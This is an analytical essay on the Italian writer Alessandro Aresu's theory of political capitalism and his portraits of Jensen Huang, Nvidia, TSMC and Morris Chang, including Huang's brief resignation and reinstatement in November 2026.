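# Alessandro Aresu on Nvidia, Jensen Huang and the people of the chip supply chain

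## Who Aresu is and why he writes about companies

Alessandro Aresu is an Italian political philosopher and policy adviser who writes about the rivalry between the United States and China. He studies this rivalry through the companies that make chips and other advanced technology, and the people who built those companies. His recent work centres on Nvidia, an American company that designs most of the chips used to train and run AI models, and TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures them. Aresu argues that such firms now operate under "political capitalism", a term he took from the German sociologist Max Weber. He uses it to mean an economy in which national security considerations increasingly determine what firms may make, buy and sell.

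### Career and books

Aresu comes from Cagliari, in Sardinia, and trained in the philosophy of law. The Sardinian daily L'Unione Sarda, in *Alessandro Aresu*, lists the jurist Guido Rossi, the philosopher Massimo Cacciari and the monk Enzo Bianchi as his teachers. Aresu dedicated his 2024 book to Cacciari, whom he calls "my teacher" (translated) in Reda's *Geopolitica dell’Intelligenza artificiale. Conversazione con Alessandro Aresu* (2024). The sociologist Paolo Perulli (2024), in *Aresu*, recalls that Aresu started with a text on the philosophy of navigation and then left philosophy for geopolitics. The change was partly due to Lucio Caracciolo, who edits *Limes*, Italy's main geopolitical review. Aresu met Caracciolo while he was a student and later became the review's scientific adviser.

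Aresu has also worked for the Italian state for more than ten years, so he writes about the officials who vet foreign investors as something of a colleague. According to an early profile from the Comune di Modena, he worked in the technical secretariat of the economy minister and on government committees for attracting investment and reforming the public administration. The Groupe d'études géopolitiques, a research group in Paris, lists among his posts board member of the Italian Space Agency, counsellor to Prime Minister Mario Draghi and chief of policy staff at the Ministry of University and Research.

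Three of his books form a series on political capitalism: *Le potenze del capitalismo politico* (The Powers of Political Capitalism, 2020), *Il dominio del XXI secolo* (The Dominion of the 21st Century, 2022) and *Geopolitica dell'intelligenza artificiale* (Geopolitics of Artificial Intelligence, 2024). The last is 576 pages long, according to newitalianbooks' *Geopolitica dell’intelligenza artificiale* (2025). He uses his free Substack newsletter, *Capitalismo politico*, to update them. Reletter's *Alessandro Aresu* lists recent issues on the Dutch machine maker ASML, on roasting a Sardinian suckling pig and on China.

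Aresu's fourth book, *La Cina ha vinto* (China Has Won), followed in 2025 and is only 144 pages long. A Heos.it notice, also titled *La Cina ha vinto* (2025), calls the book's title a methodical provocation and says that Aresu treats the contest as one between models of power, not between democracy and authoritarianism as others do. He tells the story from the viewpoint of Wang Huning, a political scientist who has advised the last three Chinese leaders. Wang toured the United States for six months in 1988 and wrote *America Against America* after returning home. Perulli's *La Cina ha vinto?* (2025) finds the book closer to a novel than to an essay.

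### Political capitalism

Aresu, de Catheu and Gressani (2023) explain in *Capitalismes politiques en guerre* that Weber, who coined the term, used it in *Economy and Society* for ancient systems that tied political power closely to economic needs. On Aresu's reading of Weber, modern capitalism broke that tie and replaced it with a new kind of rationality. The break held through the nineteenth century. In the twentieth, capitalism ran into problems of organisation and bureaucracy, and Weber and his fellow economists Werner Sombart and Joseph Schumpeter could not decide whether it should still be called capitalism.

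Aresu applies the old category to the present because he sees the tie returning. He points to governments that use trade, finance and technology for political ends, and that label certain industries "strategic" and certain firms "enemies" because of where they are based or who owns them. He also points to rivalry inside the international bodies that set technical standards, and to security bureaucracies that intrude on economic freedoms. He thinks all this goes deeper than ordinary economic nationalism.

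He gives Reda two structural reasons why this is happening now: the growing competition between the United States and China, and the weight of new technologies in economic and power relations. Rivalry makes each government worry about what the other can buy, and new technology keeps adding to the things they worry about. An aeroplane can carry passengers or bombs, and Aresu told L'Unione Sarda that drones, algorithms and operating systems also have both civilian and military uses. His earlier essay *Geopolitica della protezione*, written for *Limes* around the end of 2018, argues that once household appliances and vehicles go online, infrastructure that nobody used to think critical becomes critical. A state that wants to protect it then has new grounds to intervene.

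From these causes Aresu predicted that security reasoning would spread into trade, investment and technology until it became the distinctive political feature of the age, one that "devours" politics (his word, translated). He calls this the enlargement of national security. He told Reda that events had proved him right, and cited the thinking of Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, and of Morris Chang, who founded TSMC. Their thinking is decent evidence that people with power reason this way, but weaker evidence of how often security wins when it conflicts with money.

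Mixing security and commerce is not new either, as Aresu acknowledges. Aresu and colleagues recall that Britain restricted the movement of technology and skilled labour in the nineteenth century to protect its lead, and that the Western powers controlled exports through a joint committee, CoCom, during the Cold War. On this view, the exception is the period between the fall of the Soviet Union and the mid-2010s, when Western elites expected trade to make China and Russia more liberal. Poli and Brugnatelli (2024), in *Capitalismo politico*, go further and argue that capitalism has had a political dimension since its beginning. If they are right, Weber's label alone does not identify what is peculiar to the 2020s, and Aresu's theory has to explain it mainly by the expansion of national security.

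"Devours" is also stronger than Aresu's wording in November 2026. Speaking to Conte (2026), in *Chip, AI e sicurezza nazionale*, he described the age as a push between two contradictory forces, the enlargement of national security and the interdependence of markets. He said a country governed by security alone cannot produce the innovation and wealth it wants, and that leaving everything to the market lets somebody take political advantage, because the world is never flat. Conte then asked whether Washington now treated the stability of Wall Street as a reason of state. President Trump had just backed the return of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, while investigations into suspected chip smuggling were still open. Aresu said yes, and added that industrial structure was at stake as well as share prices. By his own account, then, security did little to override economic interests in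 that case. His 2024 formula already included interconnected supply chains, so this is a difference of emphasis, but the two-force version fits the facts better.

### The laws and the firms

Aresu studies this process by reading the legal instruments governments use (sanctions, investment screening, export controls and industrial policy) and by writing the histories of firms in the technology supply chains.

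Judging by how early he took it up, Aresu's favourite legal instrument is the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, or CFIUS. President Ford created it by executive order in 1975, and the Treasury secretary chairs it. It vets foreign investments for risks to national security. Aresu calls it a creature of "geo-law" (translated), since legal and geopolitical reasoning are inseparable in its work. Perulli (2023), in *Cina-Usa*, a review of the 2022 book, stresses that its reach includes deals that have already closed and deals that involve the United States only indirectly. When a Chinese fund tried to buy Magnachip, a South Korean chipmaker, Washington stopped the sale.

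Export controls restrict the sale of goods, unlike CFIUS, which deals with ownership. The United States keeps an "entity list" of organisations to which exporters may sell only with a licence. The list includes Huawei, the telecoms company, SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, and the drone maker DJI. Beijing has its own list of "unreliable entities", to which it added Lockheed Martin and Raytheon over arms sales to Taiwan. Courts can block government restrictions, and Perulli notes that American judges undid an early attempt to ban the video app TikTok.

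Laws of this kind only make sense to someone who knows what the firms do and who supplies them, which is why Aresu turned to companies. "If you don't study these things, you make abstract discourses," he told L'Unione Sarda, in the paper's English version. He gave Reda a list of the eleven he has studied in particular:

- in chips: ASML, Nvidia and TSMC;
- in AI and data analysis: DeepMind, OpenAI and Palantir;
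- in cars and batteries: BYD, CATL and Tesla;
- in telecoms and space: Huawei and SpaceX.

Six of the eleven are American, counting DeepMind, a London laboratory that Google owns. BYD, CATL and Huawei are Chinese, TSMC is Taiwanese and ASML is Dutch.

### From a design to a data centre

Nvidia is a fabless company, meaning it designs chips and has others manufacture them. Its main product is the GPU, or graphics processing unit, a chip that does many calculations at once and that video gamers bought long before AI researchers did. *L'affaire Nvidia* (Gabellini, 2026) names TSMC as the foundry, a company that makes chips for other firms, that manufactures Nvidia's. TSMC builds up the circuits in layers on discs of silicon and prints the finest layers with extreme ultraviolet light. Only ASML makes the machines for that step, and nobody can produce the most advanced chips without them, as Ghori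 points out in *Why the Netherlands, not Washington or Beijing, may shape AI's future*. Manufacturers then package the chip with memory, mount it on boards and assemble the boards into servers. Thousands of servers go into data centres, which need electricity to run and often water to keep cool. The industry calls the resulting capacity compute, and Aresu regards its concentration in a few hands as a geopolitical fact. He counts hundreds of firms behind a single Nvidia system, or thousands with indirect suppliers included, and some of them are Chinese.

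ASML's history shows how the laws affect a company. In 2018 the Dutch government approved a licence to export extreme ultraviolet technology to China, according to *Why ASML is the EU’s most Important Bargaining Chip*, from Bocconi University's Institute for European Policymaking. American defence officials met their Dutch counterparts in late 2018 and January 2019 to argue against the export on security grounds. Perulli writes that ASML did not sell the machines to SMIC in the end. The licensing of one supplier's machines therefore shaped what China's chip industry could make.

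Aresu's *State and prospects of the challenge to Asml's monopoly* reviews the start-ups that hope to compete with ASML. Substrate has money from the investor Peter Thiel and from the CIA's venture capital arm. xLight wants to improve the light source inside ASML's machines and has the support of Pat Gelsinger, the former head of Intel. Lace Lithography, a Norwegian firm, proposes to print with helium atoms. Aresu doubts that any of them will catch up soon, because ASML has decades of experience in optics, precision mechanics and software, and very close ties with its suppliers and customers. He thinks Washington has an interest in backing a few unlikely challengers anyway, to depend less on one Dutch firm. He argues that the Chinese attempts will continue whether or not they make money, because Beijing sees a less vulnerable supply chain as a matter of survival.

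### Why he writes about people

The subtitle of the 2022 book refers to an "invisible war", and Aresu told L'Unione Sarda that he meant "invisible" in two senses. Nobody can see with the naked eye the processes that the two powers are fighting over, such as plasma etching. And hardly anybody has heard of some of the companies and individuals "who determine the direction of the world". Aresu uses biography to address the second kind of invisibility, and he wrote about civil servants this way before he wrote about founders. The *Limes* essay introduces CFIUS partly through Thomas Feddo, who ran its daily work at the time. Feddo had been a lieutenant on nuclear submarines and had spent seven years in the American sanctions office.

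Life stories also show, as a list of sanctions would not, that engineers, students and managers keep moving between the countries that the technology war divides. The chief executives of Nvidia and AMD, the two most important American designers of AI chips, are Jensen Huang and Lisa Su, relatives who both came from Taiwan. Such cases lead Aresu to ask whether governments can collaborate while they compete.

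Aresu also claims that some individuals are weak points in the system. He told Conte that Huang personally negotiates with hundreds of Taiwanese and Korean suppliers over beer, whisky and fried chicken, and that without him the system would currently stop working. If this is true, a biography of Huang is a kind of supply-chain analysis. Aresu bases the claim on research for his 2024 book and offers no other evidence in the interview.

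The method has drawbacks. Perulli, who has reviewed the 2022, 2024 and 2025 books and admires the first two, complained in 2024 that the founders come across as heroes of labour and capital who want no unions in their way, and that the book passes over AI's effects on inequality and natural resources. He was harsher a year later, comparing the succession of powerful people in *La Cina ha vinto* to the television series *Dynasty*. He found the dedication to Chinese researchers and workers rather forced, since the workers who assemble smartphones in Shenzhen never appear, and he wanted stories of failure alongside the successes.

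Aresu's own theory gives this complaint some force. He told Reda that the relation between capital and labour is one of the field's two truly political questions, because digital life would not exist without the hundreds of thousands, even millions, of workers at companies like Foxconn, the Taiwanese electronics assembler. He includes these workers in his account of how the chain works but, judging by Perulli's reviews, has not profiled them.

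## Jensen Huang and Nvidia

Jensen Huang co-founded Nvidia in 1993 and has run it ever since, apart from eleven days in November 2026. Aresu put Nvidia at the centre of his 2024 book, and that year he also published a shorter, funnier portrait of Huang in the Italian online magazine doppiozero. *Jensenmania* (Aresu, 2024) begins with Huang's clothes and develops a theory of what he means to engineering students in Asia.

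### The leather jacket

Aresu first noticed Huang around the beginning of 2022, while writing about TSMC. He came across a three-hour video of the company's thirtieth anniversary in 2017, in which Morris Chang, TSMC's founder, leads a discussion on the future of computing with senior people from Qualcomm, ARM, Broadcom, ASML, Apple and other firms. All of them wear a jacket and tie except Huang, who wears a black leather motorcycle jacket. Like most people who were teenagers in the 1990s, Aresu knew Nvidia as a maker of graphics cards for video games, and he had never paid attention to Huang. He was surprised by how clearly Huang explained, in 2017, that the market for deep learning would grow. Deep learning is the training of many-layered neural networks, the technique behind today's AI models.

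Aresu decided to write Huang's story on 6 December 2022, while watching the ceremony at TSMC's plant in Arizona, where President Biden gave the closing speech. He admits that he mostly wanted to know whether Huang would wear a tie for the president, but Huang wore his leather jacket. Huang told the audience that he would read from a written text out of reverence for Chang, who was then ninety-one.

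In one of Aresu's readings, the jacket shows that Huang wants to be Steve Jobs, the Apple co-founder known for his dark turtleneck. Jobs admired Sony, and when he met its co-founder Akio Morita in the early 1980s, he noticed the uniforms that the designer Issey Miyake had made for Sony's employees. Jobs then wore Miyake's turtlenecks at his product launches and through his illness, so audiences watched him waste away in the same garment. After his death, managers such as Tim Cook and Jeff Williams made Apple's supply chain still more efficient, but nobody replaced him as an icon. Huang has hardly changed in thirty years apart from his white hair. Aresu writes that Huang has no tragedy to communicate and so can keep the jacket on.

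Aresu writes that Huang believes he is Steve Jobs, in the sense that he thinks he has a product that defines an era. Aresu quotes nothing from Huang to support this, so it is a guess, though a plausible one. VareseNews (2024), a local Italian news site, had called Huang the new Steve Jobs of Silicon Valley three months earlier. Aresu adds the question of what happens to the company afterwards, which became a practical question in November 2026.

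The jacket also matters to Aresu because Huang, who comes from Taiwan and speaks Chinese, has become the face of American technological power. Aresu sees him as proof of how well the United States attracts talent, and thinks Europeans underestimate what Huang's prominence means to Asian Americans. He writes that masses of young students from Singapore to Taipei and from Shenzhen to Hanoi see a technology leader who looks like them. While Italians discuss a general's latest remark, he argues, the most industrialised part of the world is thinking obsessively about Huang, or about Lisa Su of AMD.

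Huang did succeed as an immigrant, and one of the essay's photographs shows fans crowding around him in Taipei. The obsession of whole populations is harder to establish, and Aresu offers no surveys or enrolment figures for it. He overreaches when he adds that this factor alone would be enough to understand the essentials of world competition, since his own books on sanctions and export controls suggest that other factors matter too.

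### Degrees, parents and Confucius

Aresu calls Huang the most powerful denial of American technology's folklore of the college dropout. Jobs, Bill Gates, Mark Zuckerberg and Sam Altman all dropped out, and the investor Peter Thiel, a Stanford graduate himself, pays bright students to do the same. Huang took an engineering degree in Oregon at an early age, then studied for a master's at Stanford while working at electronics companies and bringing up children. Nvidia's official biography, *Jensen Huang*, confirms the degrees from Oregon State and Stanford and lists earlier jobs at the chip companies LSI Logic and AMD. Huang was about thirty when he started Nvidia.

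This is the best-supported part of the portrait, because Huang's CV is enough to confirm it. But it proves a little less than Aresu wants, since one engineer's career can show only that a founder doesn't have to drop out, not that dropping out never helps. The contrast may also have more to do with chips than with people. Gates, Zuckerberg and Altman made their names in software, which a student can write at home, whereas few people learn to design a processor outside a university or a chip company. Aresu has a stronger argument when he says that the key figures in Nvidia's rise all have very solid academic credentials, because that claim covers a company rather than one man, though he doesn't list them.

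Aresu attributes Huang's respect for study to a "Confucian" pattern (translated) combined with American opportunities. In this pattern, success means getting the best marks and the diploma, and bringing your parents to the ceremony so that they can be proud and moved. His example is Huang's 2023 speech to graduates of National Taiwan University. Huang's elderly parents were in the audience, and he greeted them in Chinese. This reminds Aresu of the "tiger mother", the demanding parent of Amy Chua's book, though he calls the idea a pseudo-ideology and the book a controversial pamphlet.

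Huang's biography complicates Aresu's appeal to Confucius. According to VareseNews, Huang moved from Taiwan to Thailand at five, and at nine his family sent him and his brother to live with an uncle in Tacoma, Washington. Taiwanese schools can therefore have had very little influence on his attitude to exams. His parents may have had more, as Huang himself believes. Pringle (2025), in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'to be a CEO is a lifetime of sacrifice'*, reports his view that they prepared him for the "pain and suffering" of leadership. Fortune's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang admits he criticizes everything his 42,000-plus employees show* (2026) also traces his habit of constant criticism to them. These are a successful man's recollections of his own upbringing, and they concern one family. Aresu asserts a link between that family and Confucius but doesn't argue for it. Parents are also proud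 at graduations outside East Asia, including in Italy.

Aresu handles the anecdotes with more irony. Huang cleaned toilets, played competitive ping-pong, worked in fast food, cooked for his employees, and lifts weights, which shows off his tattoo of the Nvidia logo. Aresu turns these into instructions for the "Asian nerd", who can't survive by study alone and has to become a ruthless manager and a frenzied salesman while seeming to have fun. He uses the stereotype knowingly, attributing the list to the "mythology" (translated) that has shaped Huang's image, but a reader who skims could still take it as a description of Asian students.

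Aresu also gives a good reason to be careful with Huang's anecdotes. In two years he listened to several hundred hours of Huang's speeches, and he still can't establish where the first leather jacket came from, because Huang tells the story differently on different occasions. The stories of childhood hardship come from the same speeches, so they deserve some caution too.

In 2026 Startmag, an Italian business site, republished *I will tell you the five commandments of Nvidia's leader, Jensen Huang* from Aresu's newsletter. Aresu uses the familiar themes of family, sport, money, suffering and food, along with the dances of *Pulp Fiction* and the markets of Taiwan, to explain how Huang made himself the most powerful figure of the AI era. This holds up well as an account of Huang's persona. In January 2026, a headline on Fortune's *Nvidia* page about Huang's expensive jackets included the quotation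 "It's the revenge of the nerds", a phrase Aresu had used of Huang eighteen months earlier. But Huang's persona doesn't explain why Nvidia ended up selling most of the world's AI chips, since many other founders have also suffered and cooked for their staff.

### CUDA and the data-centre bet

Huang and two other engineers started Nvidia to improve graphics for video games and multimedia (Hindustan Times, *How Jensen Huang shaped Nvidia's journey*, 2026). To draw a game, a computer has to work out the colour of a very large number of dots many times a second. The calculation for one dot hardly depends on the calculation for the next, so a chip with many small processing units all doing the same thing at once does this faster than a chip with a few fast ones. Training a neural network is similar work, because it consists largely of multiplying big tables of numbers. In the early 2000s, however,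 a scientist who wanted to use a graphics card for something else had to write the problem as if it were a drawing task.

In 2006 Huang announced CUDA, Nvidia's programming framework, which lets developers write general-purpose software for its graphics chips. According to Olostep's *Jensen Huang made a bet nobody believed. He just won*, a vendor's admiring retelling, almost nobody outside a few physics departments used it for the first five years. In September 2012 the researchers Alex Krizhevsky and Geoffrey Hinton won a well-known image-recognition contest with AlexNet, a neural network. Luskin (2026), in *TrendMacro conversation with Stephen Witt on Jensen Huang*, draws on Huang's biographer for a similar story, in which Nvidia kept paying to help researchers use parallel computing after the industry had given up on it, and some of those researchers were working on neural networks, which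 the AI industry had also given up on.

Olostep puts Huang's bet at hundreds of millions of dollars, while Luskin puts it at billions over a decade with nothing to show for it. In both accounts the early users are researchers, which suggests that Huang was betting on parallel computing in general and that AI was the use that paid off. Calling it a bet on AI from the start involves some hindsight. The 2017 video is better evidence of foresight than any later interview, because in it, five years before ChatGPT, Huang told suppliers and competitors that deep learning would be a large market.

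In another newsletter piece that Startmag republished, *How Nvidia's bet on data centers turned out, ten years later*, Aresu traced the growth of Nvidia's data-centre revenue. In 2014 Nvidia was pointing to rising revenue from supercomputers and data centres. Ten years later, the unit's annualised revenue was approaching $100 billion. In their 2024 conversation, Aresu also gave Reda a round figure of $100 billion for the year, and added that the segment hadn't existed fifteen years earlier, although Nvidia was already investing in it.

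Aresu's figure was slightly too low. The Stack's *"Tokens are profitable" says NVIDIA CFO, as Vera Rubin ships* gives data-centre revenue of $194 billion for the financial year that ended in January 2026, up 68%. That implies about $115 billion for the previous year, the one Aresu was talking about. Growth then sped up. In the three months to 25 October 2026, Nvidia's data-centre revenue was $107.6 billion, more than Aresu's figure for a whole year. Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026) puts that at about 93% of the company's revenue. The graphics cards Aresu remembers from his adolescence are now part of the remaining 7%. Nvidia expected total revenue of around $130 billion in the following quarter, about as much as the $130.5 billion it made in the whole of fiscal 2025, then a record (Nvidia, 2025).

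Aresu uses Nvidia's revenue to support a claim about AI. He told Reda that the main algorithms are decades old, and that the recent leap came partly from data and largely from computing infrastructure. He acknowledges that this is also Nvidia's thesis and serves its interests. "For now, Nvidia is right," he concluded (translated). The sales figures show that the richest technology companies act as if he were correct, but not how much credit compute deserves, because a company would buy just as many chips if compute were one of several necessities. Luskin calls transformers, the network design behind current language models, the big breakthrough, while Aresu mentions them in passing as one development among others. Since transformers spread partly because they run so well on GPUs, it may be impossible to separate their contribution from that of compute.

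He was also impatient with people who dismiss Nvidia's growth as a bubble. The best reason to hesitate is that Nvidia now finances some of its customers. Startmag reported in 2026 that Nvidia would invest up to $2.1 billion in the cloud company Iren, and asked whether this was another circular deal, in which a supplier gives a customer money that comes back as orders. The sum is small next to $107.6 billion a quarter. secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of the company's regulatory filing, attributes $60.1 billion of that quarter to the largest cloud companies, which can pay from their own large businesses. The other $47.5 billion came from AI clouds, industry and enterprises, and had almost tripled in a year. Most of the damage from circular financing would be in this group, which includes smaller cloud companies like Iren.

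### Head of the supply chain

Nvidia now mainly sells complete computers the size of a cupboard, and plans for filling a building with them, rather than individual chips. A large AI model doesn't fit on one GPU, so thousands of GPUs have to work on it together and constantly exchange results. A slow connection leaves expensive chips idle, so Nvidia bought Mellanox, a networking firm. The Stack reports that five years later, networking brought in $31 billion a year, ten times as much as at the time of the purchase. The current product, Vera Rubin NVL72, is a whole rack of processors and the links between them. In his annual letter for Nvidia (2025), Huang described this as a change from a chip company to a "full-stack" computing platform, meaning that Nvidia supplies every layer from the silicon to the software.

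Aresu had put it in more political terms the year before. He told Reda that Nvidia produces "systems" and is a sort of *capo-filiera*, or head of the supply chain, for them. The expression is useful because it describes power without ownership. Nvidia has no chip factories, but it decides what the system will look like and when it will ship, and hundreds of other firms plan their investment around those decisions.

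Nvidia's accounts support his claim. By November 2026 Nvidia had promised its suppliers $390 billion, up from $279 billion, according to secwatch.observer. That is more than three times its revenue for the quarter. With such large commitments, Nvidia can reserve suppliers' capacity before competitors do. But it also takes on the suppliers' risk, because it still has obligations to them if its own customers stop buying.

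Nvidia depends on TSMC to make its chips, and some of its biggest customers would like to depend on Nvidia less. Google sells Nvidia's systems through its cloud but also designs its own AI processors. Startmag described the new generation in 2026 as an attempt to reduce Google's dependence on Nvidia. Governments also affect Nvidia's sales, and the company's latest forecast assumes no data-centre computing revenue from China. Nvidia's best protection against losing customers is CUDA, because programs written for it need adapting before they can run on other makers' chips. Nvidia counted six million developers in its programme in 2025.

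### Eleven days in November

On 12 November 2026 Huang resigned as chief executive and president and left the board with immediate effect (Modica, 2026, *Nvidia, Jensen Huang si dimette da Ceo*). Colette Kress, the chief financial officer, became interim chief executive while the board looked for a permanent successor. Nvidia's shares opened 13% lower (Salerno, 2026, *Nvidia, Huang si dimette*). The company had at one point been worth more than $5 trillion, and 13% of $5 trillion is about $650 billion.

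Ripoli (2026), in *Jensen Huang si dimette da ceo di Nvidia*, quotes a post President Trump wrote the same day, naming Tim Cook of Apple as the only man who could replace Huang. Aresu had used Cook in *Jensenmania* to show that a company can outlive its icon and run better without one.

Eleven days are too few to test Aresu's claim, made to Conte, that the supply system would stop without Huang. Kress presented the quarterly results on 17 November, with record sales and the roadmap on schedule, but the quarter had closed before Huang left. Her forecast of $130 billion is slightly better evidence that the system could run without him for a while, though customers had presumably placed many of those orders months earlier. Nvidia's shares fell, which shows that investors feared Aresu might be right. Ben Thompson feared the same. "Obituaries", his essay listed on Stratechery's *Politics* page,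 treated Huang's departure as the end of Nvidia's long-term prospects.

Nvidia's chair had said that the board "does not intend" to bring Huang back, but *Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang* (Nolan, 2026) notes that the reversal came only days later. On Sunday 22 November, Trump wrote that he hoped for Huang's reinstatement, for the good of the company and the country. The board voted unanimously to reinstate him, and Nvidia announced the decision on Monday. The directors said that "input from senior levels of the United States government" had made them confident that Huang's return posed no national security risk. *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote* (Orton, 2026) reports that Trump also said that, according to the attorney general, Washington had no evidence of Huang breaking the law.

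The order of events suggests that Trump's support mattered, but it doesn't separate his influence from the market's. The directors credited the government with the security judgement, and said that their own meetings with Huang had satisfied them about his candour and ability to lead. They also had to consider shareholders, and a 13% fall would put pressure on any board even if the president said nothing.

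Even on the cautious reading, this goes beyond Aresu's usual cases, which concern what firms may make, buy and sell. Here the executive branch's opinion on national security helped to decide who would run a private company, without any of the instruments he normally studies. A CFIUS review has a statute, a procedure and a committee behind it, whereas Nvidia cited only "input" and the president stated his wishes on social media. The directors had set up a committee of independent directors after press reports that a foreign intelligence effort had targeted Huang, but they relied on that input to reinstate him before the committee had finished, and said its investigation would continue. Thompson's later essay, "The Individual Exception", described Huang as exempt from managerial oversight and predicted that there would be others.

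The reinstatement fits Aresu's view that Wall Street's stability has become a reason of state, but security concerns remained. In the same announcement, Nvidia said that it had recently formed a National Security and Export Control Committee, a standing board committee of independent directors that would hire counsel and advisers with security experience, and that it was looking for its first chief compliance officer. Trump welcomed Huang back but told the company to keep investigating its compliance with export controls, which he called a patriotic duty. Digital Journal's *Between hearings, Huang makes return to Nvidia stage* (2026) reports that Huang was on stage again by 2 December, between hearings.

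## Morris Chang, TSMC and the engineers who crossed the Pacific

Morris Chang, who founded TSMC in 1987 when he was in his mid-fifties, is the other great character in Aresu's story of computing. Aresu describes him from the same 2017 video that introduced Aresu to Huang. Chang chairs the discussion, and Aresu compares him to Pippo Baudo, the television presenter known for his ease in hosting Italy's Sanremo song festival. The heads of the other companies have all made an effort, because they want to celebrate a "living legend" (translated). Huang entertains the audience with the story of how he met Chang and their partnership began.

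The two men have stayed close. According to Caixin Global's *In Profile* (2026), Huang landed in Taiwan on 29 January 2026 and went straight to the Taipei home of Chang, who was ninety-four and in a wheelchair. They had dinner that evening at a well-known restaurant.

### From Ningbo to Taiwan

Chang was born in Ningbo, China, in 1931. He moved to Hong Kong during the civil war and then to the United States, where he attended Harvard and MIT, according to Stanford Engineering's *Morris Chang*. He joined Texas Instruments in 1958, and the company sent him to Stanford for a doctorate in electrical engineering. He also devised the company's strategy of pricing chips very low at first, which gave up early profits to win market share and larger profits later.

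Chang rose to group vice president for the company's worldwide semiconductor business and left in 1983 for another American firm, General Instrument. According to the Computer History Museum's *Morris Chang*, Taiwan's government recruited him about a year later to lead the Industrial Technology Research Institute, or ITRI, a state laboratory that develops technology for local industry. SEMI's *Oral History Interview* dates his time there, as president and then chairman, from 1985 to 1994, so he also held a senior post at a public institute for his first seven years as TSMC's chairman.

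Chang had grown up on the mainland and in Hong Kong and had spent his whole career in America, so moving to Taiwan wasn't a homecoming. "Chinese", "Taiwanese" and "American" each fit part of his life. If Aresu or his reviewers use only one of these labels to explain what he built, they leave out part of his background.

### Why rivals share a factory

In 1987 the big chip companies, including Intel and AMD, preferred to design and manufacture their own chips. Markakis (2025), in *Lecciones de estrategia y operaciones del gigante de los chips TSMC*, calls Chang's decision to make only chips that other companies had designed unusual for its time. A small firm with a good design but no factory had to ask a larger one for spare capacity. The larger firm made its own products first when demand was high, and it got a close look at a design that might compete with them.

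TSMC removed that conflict by having no chips of its own to sell. It gains nothing from copying a customer's design and would lose a great deal if customers suspected it of doing so. Nvidia and AMD, which compete to sell AI processors, can therefore both send it their plans. In an April 2021 speech translated by Xu (2021), Chang described Samsung as TSMC's fiercest competitor. Samsung also makes chips for other companies, but it sells phones and chips under its own name.

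Sharing a factory also saves money. A chip plant costs billions of dollars, most of which is the same whether the plant is full or half empty, and orders from many customers keep it full. Engineers also learn about defects from each batch, so the manufacturer with the most work tends to waste the fewest chips, which attracts more work. Chang's earlier pricing strategy at Texas Instruments relied on volume in a similar way.

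Aresu considers trust central to TSMC's model. He thinks Huang gave one of the best definitions of the company's organisation in the short speech he read at its Arizona plant in December 2022, when he described an ability to keep generating trust among customers and suppliers. Aresu's 2024 book expresses the idea as a paradox, "The lord of the machines is the servant" (translated), in a passage that Perulli places at the head of his review. In Aresu's account, TSMC rules by submitting. It does not want to become a master in the political sense, and it remains a servant so that ever more designers will come to its "court" to have their ideas reproduced without errors.

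Perulli compares this to Hegel's story of the master and the servant, as the French philosopher Alexandre Kojève read it. The master lives off the servant's work and comes to depend on him. The comparison suits TSMC, whose customers are more famous than it is but can't ship anything without it.

Trust explains why rivals are willing to share TSMC's factories, but customers also use TSMC because its competitors fell behind. *De-risking and tech supply chains* (Aresu, 2023) cites an American government report about Aurora, a supercomputer planned for Argonne National Laboratory. The project had to switch from Intel to TSMC because Intel was late with a new generation of chips.

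### Chang as a witness

Aresu cites both Chang and Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, in support of his theory of national security. Chang's view is the stronger support, because we would expect a security adviser to put security first, whereas TSMC grew rich when companies could build factories wherever it made most economic sense.

Chang made his best-known remarks at the Arizona ceremony, which Aresu watched to see what Huang would wear. "Globalization is almost dead. Free trade is almost dead," he told the guests, according to the unofficial transcript that accompanies Interconnected's *Globalization is Dead and No One is Listening*. He added that many people still wished for their return but that he didn't expect it "for a while". In March 2023 he went further and backed American efforts to slow China's progress in chips, while warning that a retreat from globalisation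 would raise prices and make chips less ubiquitous, according to an agency report carried by TechCentral as *TSMC founder supports US efforts to slow China's chip advances* (2023). He also told an audience in Taiwan that national priorities were taking precedence over globalisation, according to a Reuters story that Nenni reposted in *TSMC founder*.

All this supports Aresu's description of the change, though Chang sounds as if he regrets it. He kept pointing out the expense, estimating that chips made in Arizona might cost at least 50% more than the same chips made in Taiwan. A company free to consider only costs would be unlikely to choose Arizona, so his estimate roughly measures how much political pressure was adding to TSMC's costs.

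Concern about the security of chip supplies brought subsidies for the Arizona plant and improved its chances, but Chang had wanted to build factories in the United States long before. He said in the same speech that he had dreamed of it since 1987, because his background was mostly American. TSMC broke ground on a factory in Camas, Washington, in 1995, when few people talked about the security of chip supplies. The factory ran into problems with costs, people and culture, and the "dream fulfilled became a nightmare fulfilled". TSMC took several years to resolve these problems. Chang presented Arizona as the old dream revived with the help of federal, state and local government.

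He also described what TSMC had learned from Camas. The company hired almost 600 engineers in America and sent them to Taiwan for a year to a year and a half of training, alongside about as many Taiwanese engineers. More than a thousand people were ready before the Arizona plant produced its first wafer, the silicon disc from which chips are cut. Interconnected concludes that TSMC couldn't find enough qualified Americans, while Chang called the training a very good sign. Both can be true. TSMC started volume production in Arizona at the end of 2024.

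Aresu made a similar point about the workforce seven months after the speech. He thought it was premature for the White House to celebrate $470 billion of promised industrial investment without facing the shortage of workers, especially technicians and blue-collar workers. He quoted Bob Noyce, a co-founder of Intel, who said in 1989 that to beat Japan, America mainly needed "mothers who say proudly, 'My son, the manufacturing engineer.'"

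### The magnet

Aresu writes more often about people who moved from Asia to the United States than about Americans who fly to Taiwan to learn their trade. He told Reda that the United States is certainly the world's greatest magnet for talent, and that first- and second-generation immigrants from China, Taiwan, India, South Korea, Vietnam and nearby countries play a very important part in its large technology companies. Besides Huang and Lisa Su, he names Sundar Pichai of Alphabet and Satya Nadella of Microsoft, both born in India. He asks whether American technological power will suffer if tension between Beijing and Washington reduces the flow of Chinese talent.

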